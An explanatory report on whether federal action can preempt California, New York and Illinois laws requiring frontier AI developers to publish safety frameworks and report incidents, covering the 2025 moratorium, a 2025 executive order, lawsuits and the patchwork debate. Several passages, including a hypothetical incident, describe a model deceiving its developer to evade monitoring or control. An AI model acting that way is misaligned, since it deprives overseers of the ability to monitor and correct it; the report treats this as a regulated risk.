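# Federal preemption of state safety rules for frontier AI developers

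## What do states require of frontier AI developers, and what could override it?

Three state laws contain most of the binding US rules on how companies develop frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that take the most computing power to train. California, New York and Illinois each require the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, publish a report with each new model and notify the state of serious incidents. Congress has passed no equivalent. Since 2025, the Trump administration and some members of Congress have tried to displace the state laws, at first without a replacement and later in exchange for federal rules. Displacing state law with federal law is called preemption.

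The outcome matters beyond the three states because developers offer the same models nationwide. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls the laws' combined effect a "de facto national compliance standard" in its client alert *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling, the Springfield Business Journal reported. President Trump argues for overriding the states so that companies do not face "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", according to a quotation in the law firm ZwillGen's account of his December 2025 executive order.

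Most state AI laws and bills concern matters other than frontier safety, such as chatbots, deepfakes and hiring software. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts New York's focus on catastrophe with the usual concern for bias and consumer deception. People debating preemption often count all these laws and bills together, so figures like LexisNexis's (2025) count of 40 states that enacted AI laws in 2025 don't show how many states regulate frontier safety.

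### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. In express preemption, a federal statute explicitly forbids states to make or enforce laws on a given subject. A 2026 House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, contains a clause of this kind. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes it as aimed at state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

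Conflict preemption needs no such clause. A court can find it where a company cannot obey both laws at once, or where the state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. The courts have read both grounds broadly, according to Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, a primer for the Congressional Research Service. Obeying both laws can count as impossible even if the company could avoid the clash by taking its product off the market. And a state law can obstruct federal goals by disturbing a uniform national system that Congress meant to create. A federal frontier AI statute with no preemption clause at all could therefore still knock out parts of the state laws. (Courts also recognise field preemption, where federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that it leaves the states no room.)

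How much state power survives depends on whether Congress sets a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law group, gives the Clean Water Act as an example of a floor, because it displaces state pollution standards that are weaker than the federal one but leaves stricter ones in place. According to a Duke University guide (2022), Congress creates a floor by pairing an express preemption clause with a savings clause that preserves stricter state requirements. If Congress required developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, as California does, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under a floor but not under a ceiling.

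A president cannot override state AI laws alone. An executive order is an instruction to the executive branch, as the law firm Steptoe's *Executive Order on AI* points out, and preemption requires federal law. The Institute for Law & AI notes that Trump's order does not purport to cancel state laws by itself. Federal agencies can preempt state law, but only under power Congress has given them, and the Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) argues that Congress has not delegated such power over AI to the president. The dispute continued in late November 2026, when the privacy group EPIC contended that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But an order can tell agencies to put pressure on states, including through the courts.

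All three state statutes let the state recognise a federal incident-reporting rule that is roughly equivalent to its own or stricter. A developer can then satisfy the state's reporting duty by meeting the federal one, although Illinois will accept a federal rule only if it also requires independent audits.

### Process rules and outcome rules

Whether a preemption proposal would override a state rule often depends on whether the rule governs process or outcomes. A process rule governs how a developer must work, for example by requiring it to publish a safety framework. An outcome rule forbids or penalises a specified harm or use, however the developer worked. For example, a ban on discriminatory decisions by hiring software applies even if the developer designed the software carefully.

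The three frontier laws consist almost entirely of process rules. California deliberately retreated to this approach after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The analysis of its successor for the California State Assembly describes a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. That successor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, sets no maximum level of risk. Each developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and the state can penalise it for departing from them. As written, SB 53 is not violated by a company that adopts lax thresholds, describes them honestly and keeps to them.

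A catastrophe is not in itself a violation of any of the three laws. If a developer met every disclosure duty and followed its framework, but its model still contributed to a disaster, victims would have to sue under generally applicable law, such as negligence or product liability, which the frontier statutes leave in place. A federal bill that preempted the states' process rules but not generally applicable law would therefore remove the duties that apply before a disaster while still allowing victims to sue afterward.

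### Whom the laws cover

The three laws are similar because New York and Illinois copied California's. New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, before California acted. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad obligations without enough specificity, and she signed it only after lawmakers agreed to changes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes how the amendments, contained in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), brought the act into line with California's law. Illinois followed with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

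All three laws use the same two thresholds. The first is the computing power used to train a model. A frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train (a one followed by 26 zeros), including later training such as fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. The second threshold is revenue. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer and has the heaviest duties. A company doesn't need to be headquartered in the state to be covered. New York's law, for example, applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York.

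These numbers may change. The California Department of Technology must review the definitions set out on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page every year, starting by January 1, 2027, so that they keep up with the technology. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass.

The laws also address the same harm. They define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes falls in a company's share price and risks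 from information that is already publicly available in much the same form.

### From the framework to the release

For example, a company with revenue above $500 million becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that will pass the threshold, before the model is ready to sell.

Its first task is to write a safety framework (a "frontier AI framework" in the statutes) and publish it on its website. The framework must cover ten topics. Several bear directly on the model's dangers: how the company judges whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies if so, and how it uses outside parties to assess both the risks and the safeguards. The company must also describe how it

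- reviews these assessments before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
- manages the risk from in-house use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight;
- protects unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, from theft or tampering;
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- makes sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out;
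- draws on national, international and industry standards;
- decides when to revise the framework.

The company must then follow its framework and review it at least once a year. These rules don't prevent the company from weakening the framework, but if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

While the model is still in-house, the company sends the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California these go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services through the portal on its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. They are confidential and exempt from public records requests. The company may also give outside evaluators access to the model before release, since the laws do not treat access for evaluation as a release.

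The company must publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must include the release date, the languages and types of output that the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use and a way to contact the developer. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. The information can go in the "system card" or "model card" that many developers already publish with a new model. A company may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain the redactions as far as it can and keep the full text for five years.

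None of the three states' laws requires a developer to get a model approved or lets officials review a model and block its release. New York and Illinois do require large developers to file a statement of their ownership and contacts and to pay a share of the administrative costs. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit.

After release, a developer's main duty is to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days of discovery in California and 72 hours in the other two states. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Under these provisions, a developer must report the theft of a model's weights, or the loss of control of a model, only if it results in death or bodily injury. The developer must also report when a model deceives it to subvert controls or monitoring, even if nobody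 is hurt, provided that this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only large frontier developers face civil penalties for violating these duties, and only the state attorney general can sue for them. A developer can be penalized for failing to publish or file a required document, failing to report an incident, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance, or failing to follow its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California. New York and Illinois set the same maximum for a first violation but allow up to $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company subject to these penalties, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, though several violations could add up.

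### When the duties begin

| Law | Governor's signature | Start |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | December 19, 2025; amendments March 27, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | July 6, 2026 | January 1, 2027; safety framework and audits January 1, 2028 |

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the California dates. Published accounts disagree about when RAISE takes effect, probably because the date changed. The version Hochul signed in December 2025 was to take effect 90 days after it became law. The amending bill changed the date to January 1, 2027, which is also the date in the state's official online code (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law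 firm Wiley, traces the amending bill's path.

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The statute also gives companies until January 1, 2028 to publish a safety framework, though summaries tend to mention only the delay for audits. The later deadline makes little practical difference to developers that California already covers, because California has required them to publish a framework since January 2026.

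## How did Congress and the White House try to stop state AI laws?

In May 2025, before any governor had signed one of the three frontier laws, the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. That attempt failed in the Senate. Opponents of state regulation have since tried conditions on federal grants, preemption by federal agencies, and lawsuits. By early December 2026, none of these had displaced a frontier safety law.

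### The 2025 moratorium

The House included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in section 43201(c) of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget bill that also contained President Trump's tax cuts. The moratorium would have barred state and local governments from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted criminal laws, generally applicable laws that treat AI like other technology, and laws meant to make AI easier to deploy. The House proposed no federal rules to replace the blocked state laws. A law like SB 53, which singles out AI developers and carries civil penalties, would have been unenforceable until 2035.

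Republicans used a budget reconciliation bill because it needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. But under the Byrd rule, senators can strike any provision of a reconciliation bill whose effect on federal spending or revenue is merely incidental to its policy aim. A plain ban on state laws looked vulnerable to that challenge.

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of new funding. His June 5 text tied the ten-year pause to $500 million in new funding for the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which helps states extend high-speed internet, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. A state would have had to pause its AI laws only if it took the money. Critics feared that the condition would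 also apply to the rest of BEAD, a program of more than $42 billion.

Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed the moratorium, and that it was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. The opposition was broader. It included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Some Republican senators valued their own states' AI rules or disliked the threat to popular internet grants, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, defended state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. Most of the public argument was about consumer protection, and little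 of it was about catastrophic risk.

Cruz tried to save the measure by bargaining with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who worried about its effect on state laws on children's safety and privacy. They agreed on five years instead of ten, with exemptions for certain state laws. Blackburn then backed out during the final voting session, saying the provision could still let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (MeriTalk, *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*). She and Cantwell offered an amendment to remove the moratorium, and early on July 1, 2025 the Senate adopted it by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against the amendment.

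The 99–1 vote is poor evidence that senators oppose preemption itself. Cruz voted to strip out his own measure, presumably because it was already lost. Both sponsors of the amendment favour federal preemption or a uniform national standard in some form. Blackburn's stated objection, quoted by MeriTalk, was that Congress should first pass "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and online privacy. In March 2026 she released a draft AI bill that would override conflicting state laws. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom writes in a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation, WLF (2026), that Cantwell supports a uniform federal standard. The vote shows that almost no senator was prepared to defend a moratorium without federal rules to replace the state laws, but the Senate did not vote that night on preemption in exchange for such rules.

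### Grant money and the defense bill

Three weeks later the administration itself proposed tying federal funding to states' AI laws. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on July 23, 2025, says that AI-related federal funding should not go to states "with burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds", but that states may pass "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". The plan recommends that agencies consider a state's regulatory climate when they award discretionary grants, but it does not define a burdensome law or name one.

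In November 2025, House Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the defense authorization bill, which attracts unrelated measures because Congress passes it every year. They gave up in early December after members of both parties objected.

### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws days later, on December 11. Its text (Federal Register, 2025) describes it as a stopgap until Congress sets a national standard. A president cannot cancel state laws, so the order assigned tasks to four federal agencies. It also asked White House advisers to draft a proposal for Congress, which they delivered in March 2026.

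| Agency | Task | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | Created on January 9; a broader task force is absorbing it |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Apparently still unpublished |
| Commerce Department | Make states on the list ineligible for leftover broadband money | March 11, 2026 | Guidance incomplete at the end of September |
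| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Start considering a federal disclosure standard that overrides state ones | 90 days after the Commerce list | Deadline apparently never triggered |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Proposed in July; no final version known |

The broadband penalty and the FCC's deadline both depended on the Commerce Department's list of state laws. The department had to include, at a minimum, laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that compel companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. The Institute for Law & AI expected the list to include Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Of the two required categories, the one on disclosure could cover the frontier laws, because they mostly require publication and reporting.

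Commerce did not publish the list on its due date, though some web pages state that it did. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on April 24 that neither the list nor the broadband rules had appeared. Both were still missing on June 22, according to Jung's WLF commentary. There is no sign that Commerce has released the list since, though the later evidence is indirect, coming from the broadband program.

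**Broadband money.** Far more money was at stake here than in Cruz's bill. After the administration cut the cost of BEAD's construction projects, about $21 billion remained for other uses. On March 6 the head of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of Commerce that runs BEAD, postponed guidance on how states could spend it and which states might be ineligible (Broadband Breakfast, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*, 2026). In September NTIA announced that some of the money would pay for a new round of bidding and that it would outline other uses later (Neenan, *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*, 2026). At the end of that month states were still waiting for the rest (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026). By then Commerce had repeatedly missed its own deadlines, and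 senators of both parties, including the Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, were pressing it for answers (Roll Call, *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds*, 2026).

Such a condition also has a weaker legal basis than Cruz's would have had. Congress can attach conditions to the money it grants, but an agency can add only those that the statute allows. When Congress created BEAD in 2021, it did not make funding depend on a state's AI laws. The order reflects this limit by asking for ineligibility only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

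Beyond broadband funding, the order required every agency to review its discretionary grants and decide whether it could withhold them from states whose AI laws conflicted with the order. A state that already had such a law could still qualify by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasted. With such an agreement, California could keep SB 53 on the books and receive the money, but its attorney general could not sue anyone for violating it during that time.

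Of the order's steps, its request to the FCC came closest to the substance of the frontier laws. It asked the commission to consider a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state rules. But the commission's 90 days were to start when Commerce published its list, so the delay at Commerce left the commission "in limbo", in the words of the WLF commentary. Even with a list, the commission would have had to show that its authority over communications by wire and radio extends to AI developers, which would be hard without new legislation.

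The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a proposed policy statement in July 2026, almost four months late. It relies on the FTC Act's ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that a company could be deceiving users if it secretly steers its AI system toward an ideological goal when they expect accurate answers. The FTC argues that a state law forcing a company to do this must give way, because the company cannot obey it without breaking federal law. The commission applied this argument to Colorado's law, which it described as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

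FTC commissioners approved the proposal 2–0 and took comments until July 31. The digital rights group EFF (2026) asked them to withdraw it. EFF argued that the FTC has no power to preempt state AI laws that Congress has left alone, and that the proposal violates the First Amendment because it would make the commission a judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough. A policy statement also only explains how an agency reads the law, and courts need not accept that reading.

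In any case, the FTC's theory hardly applies to the frontier statutes, which don't tell a developer what its model must answer. A developer's safeguards may well change some outputs, for instance by making a model refuse questions about weapons, but the developer chooses those safeguards and has to describe them publicly, so it is difficult to see what would be deceptive.

The order did not stop states from legislating. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order, and Pritzker signed the Illinois law the following July. Republican legislators also kept writing AI bills, according to *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (Levy 2026, Associated Press). Axios reported that the White House was contacting legislators in Republican states to get bills changed, and described the result as a "whack-a-mole approach". Such informal pressure needs no legal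 authority and leaves little public trace, so its effect on bills that never passed is hard to judge.

### The litigation task force and its successor

The Justice Department was the only agency to meet its deadline. The Attorney General set up the AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026, in a memo to all employees (Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026)). The order made challenging state AI laws the task force's "sole responsibility."

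That arrangement lasted less than a year. In November the department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, named after the term Trump had told agencies to use for AI. It will pursue foreign states, criminal gangs, and companies or individuals that use AI for fraud. It will also absorb the litigation unit, according to an October 13 memo by Attorney General Todd Blanche. *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the memo, citing a report by Nextgov.

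The department can still sue states after the merger, and Trump has not withdrawn the order. But challenging state laws is now only one of several jobs for the group, whose announced priorities mostly concern criminal matters. On December 3 the Department of Justice (2026), working with the new task force, published guidance on how prosecutors will judge the compliance programs of companies that develop or use AI. When it came out, one of the task force's leaders encouraged companies to welcome independent testing. That is somewhat at odds with the campaign against state laws, since one of those laws requires independent audits.

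### The interstate commerce argument

A task force can only ask a court to strike down a law, so it needs a legal ground. The order suggests arguing, in particular, that existing federal regulations preempt a state law or that the law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. The preemption argument is of little use against the frontier laws while Congress has passed no comparable rules for them to conflict with.

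The second ground is the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and courts have inferred that states may not discriminate against or unduly burden that commerce, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. For AI, the argument is that a developer that trains one model and offers it everywhere cannot sensibly follow one safety framework for Californians and another for Texans, so California's rules in practice govern how the developer works across the country. The order also accuses states of regulating "beyond State borders".

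The Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* is an obstacle to the argument that state AI laws are invalid because they control commerce outside the state. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs born to sows kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. Almost all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, so the cost fell mainly on farmers elsewhere, who said they would have to rebuild their operations to satisfy one state. They asked the Court to treat state laws as almost automatically invalid if their practical effect is to control commerce outside the state, and all nine justices refused.

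The producers also lost on a second theory, based on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Under *Pike*, a court can strike down a law that treats everyone alike if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. Five justices thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, but one of them, Amy Coney Barrett, held that judges could not weigh economic costs against a moral interest in animal welfare, so the producers fell one vote short. Six justices kept the *Pike* test available for future cases.

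This leaves an opponent of SB 53 with few strong arguments. A claim of discrimination would probably fail, since the law applies equally to companies from every state and several of the largest developers are based in California. Under *Pike*, the challenger would have to show that the burden of publishing a framework and reporting incidents outweighs the benefit of protection against mass casualties, and a court may find public safety easier to weigh than the treatment of pigs, which was at issue in *Ross*. A better argument may be that *Ross* concerned goods sold inside California, whereas the frontier laws also govern training and in-house use that can take place entirely elsewhere. The Court in *Ross* did not rule out objections to laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state. A state would answer that a company offering its model to residents has such a connection.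 No court has ruled on this question for a frontier law.

### What the lawsuits have tested

The Justice Department's one reported success came in Colorado, whose AI Act of 2024 required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act on April 9, 2026, and the department joined the case two weeks later. It based its argument on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection rather than on interstate commerce, saying the act pushed companies to take account of characteristics such as race and sex. Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement the day the department joined, and the court ordered a halt three days later.

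Jung's WLF commentary counts this as the task force's first win. It had practical effect, but the state had agreed to the pause, so the court did not need to decide whether the department was right about equal protection. Colorado has since replaced the act with a narrower law. The equal protection argument would not apply to the frontier statutes, because they impose no duties concerning discrimination. Jung also points out that lawsuits can challenge only one law at a time, and that the department would find it harder to bring a case without a private plaintiff like xAI.

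Another xAI suit, over California's AB 2013, bears more closely on frontier safety. The law requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. In December 2025 xAI challenged it in federal court, arguing that it compels speech in violation of the First Amendment and takes the company's trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 a judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued. That preliminary ruling did not settle the constitutional questions, but it is a discouraging sign for anyone planning to challenge SB 53 as compelled speech, particularly since SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish.

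As of early December 2026, neither the Justice Department nor any company is known to have sued in federal court over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 may have gone unchallenged because they don't take effect for another few weeks. xAI sued over AB 2013 three days before it took effect, and over Colorado's act less than three months before it was due to take effect. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, so timing cannot explain the lack of a known lawsuit against it.

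## Do differing state rules impose a harmful patchwork?

Whatever the courts decide, supporters of preemption also argue that a mix of state AI rules is bad policy. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, put this case to a House Judiciary subcommittee on September 18, 2025, eleven days before Newsom signed SB 53. His *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (2025) contains most of what the White House and industry groups also argue:

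1. A developer builds a frontier model once, for the whole country, so one large state's rule binds it everywhere.
2. State rules differ in ways that matter.
3. The differences cost enough to slow American developers, above all in their race with China.
4. A single federal rule would solve the problem.

Trump had called in July for "one commonsense federal standard that supersedes all states". Darrell Issa, the California Republican who chaired the hearing, objected to "a patchwork of conflicting state laws", according to Bloomberg Government's *'Californication' of AI Renews Republican Push for Federal Rules* (2025).

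The term "patchwork" covers three complaints. State duties may conflict, so a company cannot obey them all. They may overlap, so it does the same paperwork several times. Or one large state may in effect set policy for the nation, which can happen even if every state has the same rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise treats conflicting laws and domineering "outlier states" as separate reasons why Congress has preempted state technology laws.

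### One state's rule binds everywhere

This premise is largely correct, because developers offer the same models and publish the same safety frameworks nationwide. Thierer concludes that companies across the country must meet "the most aggressive regulatory baseline", although most Americans had no vote on it.

His objection would apply even if the three laws were identical, because it is about who decides. When New York and Illinois adopted California's model, more voters gained a say, but people in the other 47 states still had none.

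On the other side, a catastrophe of the kind these laws address would cross state borders, so Texans also get whatever protection California's rules provide. Removing those rules before Congress has its own would leave each developer to set its own policy for the whole country. Thierer argues that the Constitution gives Congress the lead role in interstate commerce and that light regulation can be a deliberate national choice. He credits such a choice in the 1990s with American dominance in computing.

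### How the three laws differ

Thierer's examples of inconsistent terms include "high risk" AI and "consequential decision". Those terms come from laws on automated decisions, such as Colorado's, and do not appear in the frontier statutes of California, New York and Illinois. The three statutes define a critical safety incident in the same words, but some of the duties they impose differ (New York State Senate; Illinois General Assembly; AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

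| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
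| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Ownership filing | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower rules in the act | Yes | No | Yes |

New York deliberately set a different deadline from California's. Hochul had proposed California's 15 days and would have required a report only once an incident had definitely happened. New York legislators insisted on a 72-hour deadline and on reports based on reasonable belief, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Illinois later chose the same 72-hour deadline.

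None of these differences forces a company to break one state's law to obey another's. A higher fine doesn't require a company to do anything more. California and New York don't forbid the audit that Illinois requires, and the auditor would mostly check duties that those two states also impose. A company can extend whistleblower protections to its New York staff even if the law doesn't require it. All three statutes also let a developer redact published documents where another state's law requires it, which removes one obvious source of conflict.

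The complaint about duplicated paperwork is stronger. The quarterly summaries of risk from in-house use could alone require a large developer to make twelve submissions a year of what may be the same document. New York and Illinois require nearly identical ownership details on different schedules, and each can charge $1,000 for each day a required filing is missing. A company can meet a state's incident-reporting duty through a recognized federal standard, but a filing in New York does not count in California. The legislatures could fix this by having each state accept the others' filings.

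Supporters of preemption can reply that states may enforce the same wording differently. All three laws ban "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, for example, but the three attorneys general could interpret that phrase differently, and each could seek a penalty for the same statement. Two of the laws haven't taken effect, so nobody knows yet how far enforcement will diverge.

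*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, helps to explain why the laws ended up so similar. It compares nine documents and covers developments through June 2026. Six are state bills: the three that became law, California's vetoed SB 1047, and pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The other three are the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the commitments that AI companies signed at the 2024 Seoul summit, and a transparency framework that Anthropic proposed to legislators. All nine call for a safety framework, some form of publication, risk assessment and steps to reduce the risks.

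CSIS found that modest bills close to industry practice became law, while the most demanding proposals failed. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. An early version of the RAISE Act would have barred the release of high-risk models, but lawmakers removed that provision. Legislators also removed mandatory outside evaluation from drafts of both SB 53 and RAISE, so Illinois went against the trend by keeping its audits. CSIS compared the texts and didn't measure how companies behave. It also gives Illinois's usual reporting deadline as 15 days, but the enacted law sets 72 hours, so the states differ somewhat more than CSIS suggests.

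### An incident discovered on a Monday

Suppose that at noon on a Monday in 2027 a large developer discovers that one of its models has used deception to get around the company's monitoring. It happened in ordinary in-house use, outside any test, and it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, so it is a critical safety incident in all three states. Nobody is in immediate danger. The company owes:

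- New York, a report to the office in the Department of Financial Services by noon on Thursday;
- Illinois, a report to the emergency management agency and the attorney general, also by noon on Thursday;
- California, a report to the Office of Emergency Services by the Tuesday of the third week, 15 days after the discovery.

The states require much the same content: the event's date, why it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved in-house use of the model. The company can therefore satisfy all three laws with one report written to the strictest standard, but it must send that report to all four offices by noon on Thursday. Each state lets the company file an amended report if it learns more later.

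If the incident did pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would have until noon on Tuesday to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The wording of this duty is almost the same in all three laws, so one call might satisfy them all if the authority has jurisdiction. The laws don't clearly provide that the call replaces the reports to the state offices, so a careful company would make the call and file the reports.

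The start of the reporting period could cause more trouble than its length. If the company's engineers had seen logs at noon on the previous Friday that gave them reasonable grounds to believe an incident had occurred, but confirmed it only on Monday, the Illinois report would be due at the moment of confirmation, while California's 15 days would arguably be just beginning. New York's statute lists both starting points, joined by "or", which leaves some doubt about whether a company may wait for the later one. The safe course is to follow Illinois and report while the investigation is still under way.

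This supports Thierer's point about national reach better than his point about confusion. A developer will probably build a single process around the 72-hour deadline, so California's longer deadline will make little practical difference.

### What the differences cost

There appears to be no published estimate of what it costs a developer to comply with three frontier laws instead of one. The closest is in the American Enterprise Institute's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, in which the institute's Will Rinehart describes asking leading language models to read the RAISE Act and estimate how many hours compliance would take in the first year and in each later year. He did this before lawmakers rewrote the act in 2026, so the estimates cover duties that have since changed. They also cover only one state's act, so they don't measure the extra work created by differences between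 state laws.

Rinehart had tried the method earlier, in *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S.?* (2025). He told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers at companies subject to new California privacy rules and to a proposed federal rule on AI reporting. He reported that the chatbots estimated much higher costs than officials had, and took this as a sign that officials underestimate costs. In his later piece on New York, he described the result more mildly, saying the chatbots' figures were often similar to the official ones but their ongoing costs were higher. A difference between a chatbot's estimate and an agency's doesn't show which is closer to what companies actually spend.

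Other cost figures in this debate concern laws other than frontier safety rules. Thierer's sources on the cost of state regulation include Rinehart (2025), *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, which used four language models to estimate that AB 1018, a bill on automated decision systems, would cost each company $2 million to $6 million over a decade. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce warns of costs of nearly $16,000 a year for a small business in California, but his figure comes from privacy and cybersecurity rules. His example is a coffee shop owner who might think twice about using AI, rather than a company that trains frontier models.

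The heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a hypothetical compliance cost of $5 million a year would be less than 1% of revenue for any of them. Much of the work also isn't new, because the leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily when California passed its law. Thierer's warning that paperwork favors big companies over small ones applies less to these rules than to most regulation, though smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic transparency report and report incidents.

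The argument about China depends on the costs being large enough to delay American models. Thierer and Kevin Frazier wrote in 2025 that a growing patchwork "could undermine U.S. AI innovation". *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off at the Knees*, an article on the New York State Senate's website, quotes them and replies that they exaggerate the costs of regulation and play down the harms of having none. None of the cost figures above shows that a frontier law has delayed a model. Supporters of preemption could answer that the real damage comes from distracted engineers and cautious lawyers, which compliance budgets don't record, and that even a short delay matters in a close race. That answer would be much stronger with a documented case of SB 53 delaying a release.

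### What a single federal rule would cure

A federal ceiling would end the duplication. In the Monday example, the company could send one report to one office. A federal floor would end less of it, because Illinois could keep its audits and New York its ownership filings. A moratorium with no federal rules would also end the duplicate paperwork, but only by ending the duties themselves. Thierer's testimony leaves that option open, although the Carnegie Endowment found that Congress does not typically preempt state law without a federal replacement.

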